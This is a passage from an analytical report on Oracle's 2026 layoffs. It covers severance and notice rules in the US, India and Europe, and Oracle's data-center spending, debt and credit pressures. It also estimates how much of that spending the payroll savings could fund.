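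The letter's signers also cite 90-day notice laws in New York and New Jersey. Any employees given 90 days' notice would have stayed on the payroll until late June, while those given nine days had left long before the May 31 headcount. The US count of 49,000 therefore probably includes some, but not all, of the people laid off in March.

A notice period can also reduce severance. IBTimes UK reports that Oracle adjusted the payout in states with notice periods, and People Matters says some employees objected to Oracle counting their notice pay as part of their severance. If Oracle deducted all 60 days, an employee entitled to eleven weeks of severance would get less than three weeks on top of the notice pay.

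Strauss Borrelli, a class action law firm, says it is investigating whether Oracle owes the Kansas City employees 60 days' pay. Such firms often announce investigations to find clients, and laid-off Oracle employees do not appear to have sued so far.

### Employees on H-1B visas

Notice mattered most to employees on H-1B visas, which let US employers hire foreigners for specialist jobs. Visa holders who lose their jobs have up to 60 days to find a new employer who will sponsor them, move to another immigration status or leave the country, but hiring in the technology industry often takes months.

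The 60 days generally start when employment ends, which may be well after the last working day. A visa holder whose job formally ended on June 1 had until about July 31, four months after the email, while one with nine days' notice had only until about June 8. The letter's signers therefore asked Oracle to keep all H-1B employees on its payroll through at least June 1 and to help transfer their visa petitions to new employers. In the survey, one visa holder wrote that they had a seven-month-old baby and had received ten days' notice, and another wrote that they might have to leave a fiancée behind.

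Some American lawmakers took an interest in Oracle's H-1B petitions because the company seemed to be seeking foreign workers while it was dismissing staff. People Matters reported that Oracle filed about 3,126 petitions across fiscal 2025 and 2026. Only 436 were from fiscal 2026, although that year's count may have been incomplete. The total alone is weak evidence that Oracle was seeking new foreign workers, because employers also file petitions to extend the visas of people they already employ.

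### The severance campaign and Oracle's reply

On April 17, laid-off US employees sent a letter to Oracle's management and asked for an acknowledgment by April 21. They wanted 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service, the formula Meta uses, and six months of fully paid health coverage. They also asked Oracle to review the dismissal of anyone on medical or family leave. TIME reported that more than 600 people had signed. The campaign's page lists more than 200 confirmed signers and more than 600 people "engaged in conversation," so the number of signatures may have been lower, at least at first. A separate public petition, *Support Oracle Workers in Securing Fair Severance*, collected 1,240 signatures.

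Oracle told the employees it would not negotiate with them as a group, and according to TIME it then rejected many individual requests, sometimes with stock phrases that did not fit the person's circumstances. Oracle declined to comment to TIME. US law protects most employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union, and the signers invoked that protection against retaliation. But the law generally doesn't require an employer to bargain with a group that is not a recognized union, and Oracle says no union represents any of its US employees.

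The former employees had some leverage because Oracle wanted them to sign the severance agreement, which includes a broad release of legal claims against the company. The group wrote that a substantial number of people had not signed. Those who hold out keep the right to sue but go without severance, which is hard for someone who has just lost a salary and health insurance.

The campaign has not visibly changed Oracle's standard terms. In September 2026, Oracle still capped severance at 26 weeks and canceled unvested shares and future bonuses, according to the Free Press Journal's *Oracle Caps Severance At 26 Weeks As Layoffs Sweep India Operations*.

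In October, Chowdhury reported that Oracle was expanding a program that gives six weeks' severance to eligible US employees who leave voluntarily. It could serve as an alternative to a performance improvement plan, a formal period in which an employee must improve or risk dismissal. Oracle pays the same six weeks to employees laid off after three years of service, so the offer is poor for long-serving employees unless they expect to be dismissed over performance without severance.

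### Severance and retrenchment law in India

The Wire's *Oracle fires 12000 employees in India* and Outlook Business' *Oracle Fires 12,000 in India, More Cuts Expected Within a Month* describe the same basic package. Oracle offered 15 days' pay for each year of service, one month's notice pay, wages up to the termination date, payment for unused leave, and gratuity. Gratuity is a lump sum that Indian law generally grants to employees who leave after at least five years, even if they resign.

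Oracle also offered two extra months' salary. The Wire reported that the severance package was only for people who resigned "voluntarily and amicably," which leaves it unclear whether someone who refused to resign would lose everything above the legal minimum or only the two extra months' salary.

For example, an employee might have ten years' service and earn 100,000 rupees a month, with 15 days counted as half a month.

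| Payment | Months of salary | Rupees |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days' pay for each year of service | 5 | 500,000 |
| Notice pay | 1 | 100,000 |
| Extra payment for resigning | 2 | 200,000 |
| Total severance and notice pay | 8 | 800,000 |
| Gratuity, at most | 5.8 | 577,000 |

The gratuity is more than five months' salary because the legal formula divides a month's wages by 26 working days and multiplies the result by 15. The actual amount would often be lower, since the formula may leave out some allowances. The employee would also receive wages up to the termination date and payment for unused leave.

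An employee on Reddit described a more generous formula, with a further 15 days' pay for each year and 20,000 rupees for insurance. Business Today's *Oracle layoffs 2026* and NDTV's *Inside Oracle's India layoffs* both reported it. The two versions may describe nearly the same package, because the Reddit user did not list gratuity and one of the two 15-day payments may be the gratuity. If both payments are separate from gratuity, the employee in the example would receive another 500,000 rupees.

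NDTV also reproduced a Reddit user's question about whether severance was worse at Oracle's India Development Centre. Measured in months of salary, it was better there than in the United States. An employee with ten years' service would receive eight months' pay in the Indian example, excluding gratuity, and 13 weeks' pay under the US formula. US notice pay could narrow the gap but not close it.

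Indian law already required most of this for many employees. Chambers and Partners' *Employment 2025* (2025) explains that non-managerial employees with at least 240 days of service are entitled to a month's notice, or pay instead, and 15 days' wages for each year of service. The guide describes the Industrial Disputes Act of 1947, which India replaced in November 2025 with an Industrial Relations Code that kept this basic formula. For those employees, the two extra months were most of what Oracle added.

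Managers do not have the same protection and depend more on their contracts. Whether a senior software engineer counts as a manager depends on their duties rather than their job title. Notice periods also vary by contract, Nishith Upadhyaya of the personnel association SHRM India told the Free Press Journal. If one month was typical at Oracle, many of the people laid off in India on March 31 had probably left the payroll before the May 31 headcount, so late termination dates would explain little of the gap between that count and the reported 12,000 layoffs.

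Oracle had a good reason to pay for resignations. Indian law calls this kind of layoff a retrenchment, and someone who resigns voluntarily has not been retrenched, which makes the dismissal much harder to challenge. But employees can refuse to resign, and forcing them to do so was an unfair labor practice under the 1947 act, according to HR Policy Global, an association of personnel executives. ThePrint describes a man who got an email asking him to sign his termination letter to receive severance and lost access to his laptop that afternoon. If that account is accurate, a company would have trouble presenting his signature as a voluntary resignation.

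On April 2 the All India IT and ITeS Employees' Union (AIITEU) accused Oracle of breaking the Industrial Disputes Act, according to Careers360. The next day Raja Ram Singh, a member of parliament, wrote to the labor minister asking for urgent intervention, the news agency PTI reported. His party, CPI(ML) Liberation, said on its website that he wanted the ministry to obtain a detailed explanation from Oracle, hold it accountable for any violations and strengthen protection against sudden dismissal (*CPIML MP Raja Ram Singh demands govt intervention over mass layoffs*, 2026).

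Neither the complaint nor the letter seems to have led to any official action, and Oracle declined to comment on the layoffs. The government probably had limited power to stop them, because Indian law generally requires government permission for large layoffs in factories, mines and plantations, but not in software offices.

### Consultation in Europe

None of the countries that The Next Web named on March 31 is in the European Union, where a mass layoff by same-day email would generally be illegal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle has set aside $700M more for job cuts*, describes the EU's Collective Redundancies Directive, which applies above certain numbers of dismissals. The employer must first consult workers' representatives about avoiding or reducing the cuts and try to reach an agreement. It must then notify the authorities in writing and wait at least 30 days before the dismissals take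 effect, a period that member states can extend to up to 60 days. In October 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that dismissals without that notification are invalid and that the employer cannot fix the omission afterwards.

The representatives may belong to a union or a works council, a body that employees elect to deal with management. Oracle says some of its foreign subsidiaries have one or the other. Consultation gives the representatives time and information, but under the directive they can't veto the layoffs.

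On June 25, almost three months after the March emails, Oracle announced that it would dismiss about 526 people at four Romanian subsidiaries, according to Eurofound's *Oracle, Internal restructuring in Romania* (2026). Romania's consultation rules apply when an employer of Oracle's size dismisses at least 30 people, according to HRD's *Oracle job cuts hit Romania again as AI restructuring widens*. The employees were to get two months of garden leave, meaning paid time without work, and severance of up to twelve months' salary, twice the US maximum. HRD also reports that some of them could still use Slack and other internal systems after learning that their jobs had been cut.

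*Oracle cuts about 500 jobs in Romania as AI restructuring rolls on* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a former employee who told the Romanian newspaper Ziarul Financiar that Oracle had drawn up the list of people to lay off in the spring. If so, it matters whether Oracle consulted the workers' representatives while it could still change the list, but a single anonymous account doesn't show that it failed to. By October, Oracle had also started a collective redundancy process in Ireland, where Chowdhury reports that it planned to cut another 70 jobs, mostly in engineering and development.

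## Why investors and lenders were worried about Oracle

Oracle made a profit of $17.1 billion in fiscal 2026, but it spent far more on data centers than its business brought in, and it covered the difference mainly by borrowing. Investors and lenders worried that customers, above all OpenAI, might not be able to make the payments that were supposed to justify the spending. They mostly pressed Oracle to borrow and spend less. There is little sign that anyone outside the company demanded job cuts, although they were a fairly quick way to improve the figures that outsiders watched.

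### How a profitable company ran short of cash

In fiscal 2026, Oracle's operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash, nearly twice its profit. Most of the gap is costs that lowered profit without using cash that year. Oracle paid employees $4.8 billion in stock, for example, and recorded $7.6 billion in depreciation, that year's share of the cost of servers, buildings and other long-lived assets.

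Oracle's capital expenditure rose from $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025 to $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, but only $7.6 billion in depreciation counted against profit in fiscal 2026. Much of the rest will reduce profits in later years. Depreciation had already almost doubled from $3.9 billion in fiscal 2025, and the book value of Oracle's property and equipment more than doubled, from $43.5 billion to $100.0 billion.

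The profit figure also somewhat overstated how well Oracle's business was doing, because Oracle had a one-time gain of $2.7 billion on its stake in Ampere, a chip designer that the Japanese company SoftBank bought in November 2025.

Free cash flow shows the strain better than profit does. Oracle (2026) reported these figures with its June results. Each row covers the twelve months to the end of the month named.

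| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $20.8 billion | $21.2 billion | -$0.4 billion |
| August 2025 | $21.5 billion | $27.4 billion | -$5.9 billion |
| November 2025 | $22.3 billion | $35.5 billion | -$13.2 billion |
| February 2026 | $23.5 billion | $48.3 billion | -$24.7 billion |
| May 2026 | $32.0 billion | $55.7 billion | -$23.7 billion |

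Oracle's free cash flow was still positive in the twelve months to August 2024, at $11.3 billion. Cash from operations kept growing after that, so the decline came entirely from higher capital expenditure.

The February figure was the latest available when Oracle sent the layoff emails. Free cash flow improved slightly by May, but only because customers paid $4.6 billion for services Oracle had not yet delivered. Without those payments, it would have been -$28.3 billion.

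Oracle's capital expenditure for the year was $55.7 billion, above the $50 billion it had forecast in December. However, its managers forecast with a narrower measure, which subtracts customers' advance payments and some short-term financing connected with equipment manufacturers. By that measure, Oracle spent $47.7 billion.

### Where the money came from

The table shows the main flows of cash in fiscal 2026, from Oracle's annual report.

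| Cash in | Billions | Cash out | Billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $32.0 | Capital expenditure | $55.7 |
| Senior notes | $42.7 | Dividends | $5.8 |
| Preferred stock | $5.0 | Debt repayments | $5.9 |
| Sales of investments | $4.9 | Other uses | $1.3 |
| Short-term equipment financing | $3.3 | | |
| Employee stock programs | $1.3 | | |

The senior notes are bonds with a face value of $43.0 billion, some of which mature in 2066. Oracle received slightly less than the face value after costs. The preferred stock pays investors a fixed dividend of 6.5% a year and later turns into ordinary shares. Most of the money from investments came from the sale of Ampere, which brought in $4.3 billion.

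Oracle raised considerably more money than it used. Its cash and marketable securities grew from $11.2 billion to $31.9 billion over the year. In March 2026 it also replaced a $6 billion credit line with a $10 billion one, which it had not drawn on by the end of May. Oracle could therefore still make its payroll and loan payments when it laid people off, but its business did not generate enough cash to pay for its plans. It would depend on outside funding for as long as it kept building at this rate.

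Oracle cut its spending on share buybacks from $600 million to $95 million, but its dividend payments rose by $1.0 billion to $5.8 billion. A company in acute financial trouble would normally soon suspend its dividend.

### Contracts that have barely begun

Oracle spent so much because of its remaining performance obligations, which grew from $138 billion to $638 billion during fiscal 2026. Most of that growth came in one quarter. Oracle announced on September 9, 2025, that the total had reached $455 billion, and its shares peaked the next day.

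The $300 billion OpenAI contract probably accounts for most of that jump. If all of it was still in the total in May 2026, one customer made up 47% of Oracle's contracted revenue. The contract reportedly runs for about five years, which would average $60 billion a year. Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2026 was $67.4 billion.

Oracle had received very little of this money. It reports that no customer provided 10% or more of its revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI provided less than $6.7 billion. Oracle expects to earn the $638 billion on the following schedule.

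| Period after May 2026 | Share of the total | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 12% | $77 billion |
| Second and third years | 34% | $217 billion |
| Fourth and fifth years | 34% | $217 billion |
| Later | 20% | $128 billion |

In the second and third years, these contracts alone should bring in about $108 billion a year. Oracle has to build the data centers before it can earn that revenue.

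Oracle leases substantially all of its roughly 181 data center locations. The long-term amount it owes on ordinary leases more than doubled in fiscal 2026, from $11.5 billion to $26.6 billion. Its total commitments are larger, because leases it has signed but that have not started are not yet on the balance sheet.

### What happens if a customer cannot pay

An invented example shows how the risks build up. Suppose Oracle leases a building for 15 years at $100 million a year, fills it with chips, and rents the computing power to one AI company for five years.

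A data center project can run into trouble before the customer starts using the site. Builders may finish late, the power company may not connect it on time, or the landlord may fail to get a loan to finish the building. Oracle warns that if parts arrive late, it could be paying to run capacity that earns nothing and might also owe penalties.

Oracle's costs can still rise once a data center is running, even though it has already promised the customer a price. Electricity may become more expensive, and so may the debt that paid for the chips. Oracle says that higher interest rates could hurt the economics of its fixed-price contracts.

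The customer may then stop paying. Oracle says some of its customers may be "highly leveraged," or deeply in debt, and that parts of its cloud infrastructure business depend more heavily on a number of large customers. It checks customers' credit and takes some payments in advance, but acknowledges that this can't remove the risk. OpenAI was still losing money when it signed its contract, so its ability to pay depended on fast growth or funding from its investors.

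Oracle can still owe rent on a data center after a customer has paid every bill and its contract has ended. In the example, the contract ends after five years, and the remaining ten years of the lease cost a total of $1 billion. Oracle says that its leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length and pricing, and that it may be unable to find another use for the space on acceptable terms. The chips will also be old when the contract ends, and may be worth less than Oracle expected.

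These risks are worse in combination. OpenAI would be most likely to default if demand for AI turned out much lower than expected, and in that case other AI companies would not be looking for data centers either. Oracle would have empty buildings when every other provider did too. It might also have to write down the value of the equipment, and it would still owe the bondholders.

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to dislike Oracle's spending on AI data centers, even if both groups think it will probably succeed. If the contracts work out, shareholders will own a much larger company, while lenders will receive only the interest they agreed to.

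### What shareholders objected to

Oracle's shares closed at about $328 on September 10, 2025, the day after the company announced the $455 billion. They ended the year just under $195. By March 31, the day of the emails, they had fallen about another 29%, to about $138.

The shares then recovered quickly, to $225.78 at the end of May. That was still 31% below the September peak, but shareholders who held the stock for the whole fiscal year gained 38% including dividends. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned 30% over the same year, and an index of US technology companies returned 58%. The layoffs may have contributed to the recovery, but too many other things affected the share price over those two months to tell.

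The fall in Oracle's shares on June 11 is easier to interpret because it followed a single announcement. Oracle had just reported strong quarterly results, but the shares fell because it planned more capital spending than investors had expected, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle slides as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors* (2026). Oracle also said it would raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, half of it by selling new shares. At the late May share price, selling $20 billion of new shares would have increased the total number by about 3%, slightly reducing each existing shareholder's stake in the company.

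Shareholders were therefore pushing for less spending, but Oracle did not cut it. Their interest in job cuts was less direct. Investors pay close attention to earnings per share, and layoffs improve the version Oracle emphasizes because it includes the savings on salaries but excludes severance and other restructuring costs.

Oracle's executives also have a personal interest in this, because the company bases their pay partly on measures of this kind, according to its June results. Many large companies have similar arrangements, and this doesn't show that the executives cut jobs to raise their own pay. But it means that shareholders could encourage job cuts without asking for them.

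### Lenders charged more

In the January research note that raised the possibility of large job cuts, TD Cowen also said that US banks were pulling back from financing Oracle's data centers and that borrowing costs were rising.

Oracle's bond sales in fiscal 2026 support the second claim. The company sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 and $25 billion in February 2026, and the two sales can be compared directly at most maturities.

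| Approximate length of loan | Interest rate, September 2025 | Interest rate, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.45% | 4.95% |
| 7 years | 4.80% | 5.35% |
| 10 years | 5.20% | 5.70% |
| 20 years | 5.875% | 6.55% |
| 30 years | 5.95% | 6.70% |
| 40 years | 6.10% | 6.85% |

Rates on Oracle's five-year and ten-year bonds rose by half a percentage point, and rates on its longest bonds rose by three quarters of a point. Yields on US government bonds rose by less over the same months, so most of the increase probably reflects investors' view of Oracle. The larger increase on the longest bonds makes sense if investors were worried about what happens after the current contracts end.

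The extra cost was small, however. At the September rates, Oracle would have paid about $130 million a year less on the February bonds in the table. Its total interest expense rose 29% to $4.6 billion in fiscal 2026, mainly because it borrowed more. The higher rates mattered more as a sign of investors' concern than as an expense, and Oracle could still find buyers for $25 billion of bonds in one month.

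The claim that banks were pulling back is harder to check. Banks granted Oracle the larger credit line in March, two months after TD Cowen's note, which suggests they were still willing to lend to the company itself. But Oracle does not own most of the buildings it uses. The developers who build them also need loans, and a bank may decide that too much of its lending already depends on one tenant. Oracle's data centers could then be late even if Oracle had plenty of cash.

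Oracle responded by relying less on debt. In June it said it did not expect to sell more bonds in calendar 2026, and it turned to new shares and customers' money instead. So lenders probably influenced how Oracle paid for its data centers, but they did not get it to build fewer.

Lenders would have welcomed job cuts, since lower costs leave more money to pay interest. But TD Cowen's suggestion of job cuts does not show that a bank had asked for them.

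### The credit rating

Oracle's credit rating fell in 2026. Credit ratings are agencies' opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and many investors use them to decide what they may buy and what interest to demand.

A credit downgrade would raise the interest rate on Oracle's next bond. Oracle warns that it could also make short-term borrowing more expensive or harder to get, affect the terms on which it can lease data centers, and require it to post more collateral. Some customers might not be allowed to sign contracts with it. A low rating could therefore slow the construction Oracle needs to earn enough to repay its debt.

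Credit rating agencies usually look closely at a company's debt relative to its yearly earnings. A simple version of that ratio divides debt by earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Oracle's debt grew from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion in fiscal 2026, and the ratio rose from 3.9 to 4.3. The agencies' own figures will differ because they adjust for leases, among other things.

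To return this ratio to its level of a year earlier, Oracle would have needed about $13.5 billion less debt or about $3.5 billion more in yearly earnings. Permanently cutting a dollar from yearly salaries therefore improves the ratio about as much as canceling four dollars of construction, at least while the debt is this large. Executives who wanted to protect the rating without giving up data centers would naturally consider cutting the payroll.

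That makes the rating the most plausible link between financial pressure and job cuts, though this is still an argument about incentives. An agency that wants a lower ratio generally doesn't care whether the company lowers it by cutting jobs, selling a division, issuing shares or building less.

Oracle's restructuring was already under way in the summer of 2025, before its shares peaked, so pressure from investors and lenders cannot have started it. That pressure may help to explain why Oracle enlarged the program in March 2026.

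### The case for the spending

Oracle had good reasons to keep building data centers. Customers had already signed contracts for far more computing power than it could deliver. Its cloud infrastructure revenue rose 77% in fiscal 2026, to $18.1 billion, and growth sped up every quarter, from 55% in the first to 93% in the last. No other part of the company grew nearly as fast. Cloud applications revenue grew 11%, and software revenue fell 1%.

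Operating income rose by 17%, the same rate as revenue, so Oracle kept 31 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit in both years. But the new business appears to be much less profitable than the old one. In fiscal 2025, the direct costs of cloud and software were about 23 cents per dollar of revenue. For each dollar of revenue that Oracle added in fiscal 2026, those costs rose by about 65 cents. Part of this difference may be temporary, because a new data center costs money before it is full. If the difference lasts, Oracle will need very large sales volumes to earn a good return on what it has spent.

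Customers were also paying for part of the construction. In most of the large AI contracts that Oracle signed between December and May, the customer either paid for the GPUs in advance or bought them and supplied them for Oracle to run. By June these arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware, more than Oracle's capital expenditure for the year. Oracle does not have to borrow for those chips, and it would lose much less if a customer failed.

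Oracle had received only $4.6 billion of such advance payments by the end of May, so most of the benefit was still to come. The arrangements also leave Oracle with the lease on the building. Advance payments help close the gap during construction, but they reduce the cash Oracle receives from customers once the data center is running.

Oracle says in its annual report that it expects to have enough money for at least the next twelve months and can adjust the timing of some capital expenditure to suit its finances. That flexibility is limited, because leases are binding and delaying a data center also delays the revenue from it.

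On balance, the worries were reasonable, though they were about what might happen later. In the spring of 2026, demand was strong and Oracle's accounts showed no sign that big customers had stopped paying. It was unclear whether a few AI companies could keep paying such large bills for years, and Oracle's growth in fiscal 2026 is little evidence either way.

### Results since June 2026

Oracle's growth accelerated again in its most recent reported quarter, June to August 2026. Oracle (2026) reported total revenue of $19.3 billion, up 30% from a year earlier. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% to $7.4 billion and now made up 38% of the total. The company delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers, and almost three times as much data center capacity as in the previous quarter.

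Spending also accelerated. Capital expenditure was $28.5 billion in those three months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). That is more than half of what Oracle spent in all of fiscal 2026, and a full year at that pace would cost $114 billion. Oracle had said in its annual report that it expected spending to keep rising in fiscal 2027 and beyond.

Despite this, free cash flow was only -$5.4 billion, because operations brought in $23 billion. Oracle's profit for the quarter was $4.7 billion, so ordinary business is very unlikely to have produced that much cash. Customers probably paid large sums in advance, as the contracts described in June suggest they would. If so, customers had become one of Oracle's main sources of finance, and its cash flow could worsen suddenly if they signed fewer new contracts.

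Remaining performance obligations rose to $664 billion, a much smaller increase than those of the year before. Oracle said the new contracts would not require it to raise more money than planned. It also expects revenue of at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027, about a third more than in fiscal 2026. To reach that target, it will have to grow even faster than it did over the summer. If revenue from September to November is within Oracle's forecast range, revenue in the following six months will have to be 35% to 37% higher than a year earlier.

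Oracle began its September layoffs four days after it published these results. It was growing faster than before and had just raised a large sum from shareholders. Its spending had grown too, so financial pressure may still have been a motive, but Oracle was not in a crisis when it began the cuts.

Oracle finished selling its $20 billion of new shares by the end of August, before AI stocks fell in the autumn, so the drop did not reduce the money it raised. But the sale covered only half of the roughly $40 billion Oracle planned to raise in fiscal 2027. Since it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026, it will probably have to borrow much of the rest between January and May 2027. The interest rates lenders charge then will be a better measure of their confidence than Oracle's latest results.

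## How much data center spending the job cuts could pay for

The job cuts could pay for only a small part of Oracle's data centers. Eliminating 21,000 jobs probably saves about $3.5 billion a year at most, while Oracle's capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 was $55.7 billion. The savings could, however, cover most or all of the interest on the bonds Oracle sold that year.

### TD Cowen's estimate

The idea that layoffs would fund the data centers comes largely from TD Cowen's January research note. Capacity (2026), a trade publication, reported that the bank's analysts thought job cuts could add $8 billion to $10 billion to free cash flow. They also estimated that the OpenAI contract could require $156 billion in capital spending. By those estimates, a year of savings would cover only about 5% or 6% of the spending for that one customer.

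The estimate implies a very high saving per job. It works out to $400,000 if cutting 20,000 jobs saves $8 billion, or about $333,000 if cutting 30,000 saves $10 billion.

The average cash cost of employing someone at Oracle must have been well below $245,000 in fiscal 2025. The company's total operating expenses that year were $39.7 billion, or about $245,000 for each of its 162,000 employees, and that total includes the cost of running data centers, stock pay and charges from past acquisitions.

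TD Cowen may have expected Oracle to cut unusually expensive staff, or it may have included savings on offices and contractors. The estimate may also cover more than one year. Neither Capacity nor Stocktwits' *Oracle Analyst Warns Of 30,000 Layoffs, Asset Sale* (2026) gives the period it covers. Spread over two years, the estimate would be $167,000 to $200,000 per job per year, which is much more believable.

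### An estimate from Oracle's accounts

Oracle does not publish its total payroll, but its annual report gives the expenses of four lines of business in which staff are the main cost. The table shows each line's fiscal 2026 expenses per employee, excluding stock pay and using the average of its headcounts at the start and end of the year.

| Line of business | Expenses | Average headcount | Cost per employee |
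|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | $7.4 billion | 28,000 | $266,000 |
| Research and development | $7.5 billion | 46,500 | $161,000 |
| Services | $4.2 billion | 35,500 | $119,000 |
| General and administrative | $1.2 billion | 11,500 | $107,000 |
| Total | $20.4 billion | 121,500 | $167,500 |

The table leaves out staff who run the cloud or work on hardware because most of the expenses on those lines are for data centers and equipment. It also leaves out stock pay, which Oracle pays in shares, so canceling it saves no cash directly.

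The average of $167,500 probably overstates what Oracle saves per job, because it includes advertising, computers, travel and outside contractors, and much of that spending continues after an employee leaves. A similar calculation in SmarterArticles' blog post *Oracle Layoffs Barely Fund AI* (2026) uses the median employee's total compensation of $94,740 and arrives at about $2 billion a year for 21,000 jobs. That estimate is probably too low, because a median gives little weight to highly paid staff and the compensation figure leaves out payroll taxes.

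The $167,500 figure could also be too low. Oracle leaves some shared expenses out of its figures for individual lines, but these came to only $395 million, or about $3,000 per employee if all of them belonged to these four lines. The mix of people who left matters more, because sales and marketing, the most expensive line per person, shrank fastest. If each departure saved the average cost per employee in that line, and cloud and hardware staff cost the overall average, a reduction of 21,000 employees would save about $3.9 billion. The workforce also shrank faster in the United States, where salaries are generally higher than in India.

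At $167,500 each, 21,000 jobs cost about $3.5 billion a year and 30,000 cost about $5.0 billion. The March 31 layoffs alone would save $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion a year if they affected 10,000 to 14,000 people. Oracle would have to cut about 48,000 jobs to save $8 billion, the bottom of TD Cowen's range.

### Savings compared with spending

The table compares a full year of savings with what Oracle spent in fiscal 2026. This overstates how much of that year's spending the savings could cover, because Oracle realized few of them during the year.

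| Fiscal 2026 | Amount | Covered by 21,000 cuts | Covered by 30,000 cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $55.7 billion | 6% | 9% |
| Shortfall in free cash flow | $23.7 billion | 15% | 21% |
| Dividends | $5.8 billion | 61% | 87% |
| Total interest expense | $4.6 billion | 76% | 109% |
| Increase in interest expense | $1.0 billion | 3.4 times over | 4.9 times over |

A year of savings from cutting 21,000 jobs would have paid for about 23 days of capital expenditure at the fiscal 2026 rate. At the faster rate of June to August 2026, it would pay for 11 days. Oracle would have needed to cut about 141,000 jobs to close the whole gap in free cash flow this way, as many as it still had in May.

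Even these percentages are somewhat too high, because lower costs raise Oracle's taxable profit. At Oracle's tax rate of about 20%, excluding special items, the $3.5 billion shrinks to about $2.8 billion after tax. This affects the comparisons with capital expenditure, free cash flow and dividends more than the comparison with interest, which companies can generally deduct from taxable profit.

Oracle could have kept more cash by suspending its dividend than it would save by cutting 30,000 jobs, and it would have paid no severance. Shareholders would have disliked that, and the share price might have fallen just as Oracle was preparing to sell new shares. But Oracle had other ways to find this much money, so it was not forced to cut jobs.

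### Severance comes before savings

Layoffs cost money at first. Oracle sent the March layoff emails two months before its fiscal year ended, so the cuts could save at most a sixth of a year's pay in fiscal 2026. For 10,000 to 14,000 people, that is $280 million to $390 million. The actual savings were lower because some of them stayed on the payroll through a notice period. Oracle recorded about $818 million in restructuring expense in the same quarter.

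Oracle nevertheless partly credited "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter" for that quarter's record operating income of $8.6 billion, a measure that excludes severance costs. Operating income was about $1.6 billion higher than a year earlier, and two months of savings from the March layoffs could account for at most a quarter of the increase.

The job cuts had a small effect on costs over the full year. Sales and marketing expenses fell by $320 million, mainly because of lower employee costs. Research and development ended the year with 7,000 fewer people, but its employee costs, including stock pay, rose by $234 million. Services spent $54 million less on employees but $37 million more on outside contractors, so contractors may have taken over some of the work.

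However, severance only delays the savings. If the $818 million was all for the March layoffs, about four to six months of saved pay would cover it. Oracle would then have saved more than it spent by the end of 2026, not counting the cost of later rounds. The September layoffs added new severance that saved pay would have to cover first.

Oracle also says in its annual report that it offset "certain of the cost savings" with investments in "resources and geographies" better suited to its cloud business. It gives no amount, and the vague wording could include new staff in other roles and places. Hale (2026) reported in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* that hiring for AI and data center roles continued during the September cuts. Spending on new employees leaves less of the savings for chips, even if those employees work on data centers.

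### The first full quarter after the cuts

The quarter from June to August 2026 gives a better idea of the savings, because most of the people laid off in March had probably left the payroll by then. The table uses the September results from Oracle (2026) and again excludes stock pay.

| Line of business | June to August 2025 | June to August 2026 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | $1,886 million | $1,640 million | $246 million (13%) |
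| Research and development | $1,844 million | $1,734 million | $110 million (6%) |
| Services | $1,050 million | $1,001 million | $49 million (5%) |
| General and administrative | $288 million | $278 million | $10 million (3%) |
| Total | $5,068 million | $4,653 million | $415 million (8%) |

At that rate, these four lines would cost about $1.7 billion less over a year. Their headcount fell by 17,000 in fiscal 2026, which should have saved about $2.8 billion at $167,500 per job.

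Part of the difference is probably due to pay rises and other cost increases that would have happened anyway. If costs would otherwise have grown by 3%, the real saving was about $2.3 billion a year. Some people had also left before or during the summer of 2025, so the earlier quarter already included part of the savings. The rest of the gap suggests that $167,500 is somewhat too high, or that Oracle spent some of the savings on new staff and contractors. An estimate of $3.5 billion for 21,000 jobs is therefore more likely too high than too low.

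The $415 million decrease was smaller than the $505 million increase in Oracle's interest expense from the same quarter of 2025. Capital expenditure was almost 70 times as large as the decrease. According to SmarterArticles, Oracle also paid $324 million in cash under its restructuring plan during the quarter. Those payments temporarily offset most of the savings.

Other sources of money were much larger. Customers paid $11.4 billion in advance under their AI contracts that quarter, and Oracle received $19.9 billion from selling new shares.

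Job cuts can also reduce revenue, for example if fewer salespeople are left to win contracts. There is little sign of this so far. Software license revenue fell 15% in the quarter, but it had also fallen 12% in the same quarter a year earlier. Cloud application revenue grew 10%, about as fast as before. Lost sales might take longer to appear, because many customers sign multi-year contracts.

### Why the savings could still matter

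The best argument that the layoffs could help fund data centers is that the salary savings recur every year, while a company pays for a data center once. Over five years, the reported length of the OpenAI contract, cutting 21,000 jobs would save about $17.6 billion, and cutting 30,000 would save about $25 billion. Those savings are a small but not trivial share, 11% and 16%, of the $156 billion TD Cowen thought the contract might require.

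Oracle can also borrow the money for construction and use the savings to pay the interest. The $43 billion of bonds it sold in fiscal 2026 cost about $2.4 billion a year in interest, based on the rates on each issue. Savings of $3.5 billion would cover that with about $1.1 billion to spare, while the $1.7 billion a year suggested by the summer results would cover about 70%. Oracle would still have to repay the $43 billion, but not for years, and by then the data centers might be earning enough to cover it.

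So the headlines are partly right. The layoffs could not pay for the data centers, but they may well have made the debt easier to carry. Oracle has not said that it planned the cuts this way, and the money saved on salaries isn't reserved for any particular use.

The savings might also have reassured lenders more than their size suggests. Lenders were nervous. In January, bondholders sued Oracle, accusing it of failing to disclose its borrowing plans for the OpenAI contract in time. Cutting payroll shows that a company is willing to make painful decisions to protect its finances. An extra $3.5 billion in yearly earnings would also have been just about enough to bring Oracle's debt ratio back to its level of a year earlier. If that had lowered Oracle's borrowing costs or kept banks willing to lend to its landlords, the benefit could have exceeded the savings.

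### How investors reacted

Oracle's shares rose on the day of the emails, and several news outlets presented this as investors' approval of the layoffs. MarketBeat put the rise at 5.9%, from a previous close of $138.80.

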